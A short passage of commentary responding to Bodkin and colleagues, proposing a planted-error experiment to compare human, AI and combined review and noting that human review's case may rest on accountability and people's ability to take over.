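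Bodkin and colleagues go further, arguing that AI review can't replace human understanding until it is proven adequate. Human review has never met that demanding standard either. It would be fairer to plant the same errors in work reviewed by people alone, by AI alone and by both in different orders, then compare how many errors get through and how long each method takes. If AI alone did best, even on the errors that matter most, the case for human review would have to rest on accountability and on keeping people able to take over.
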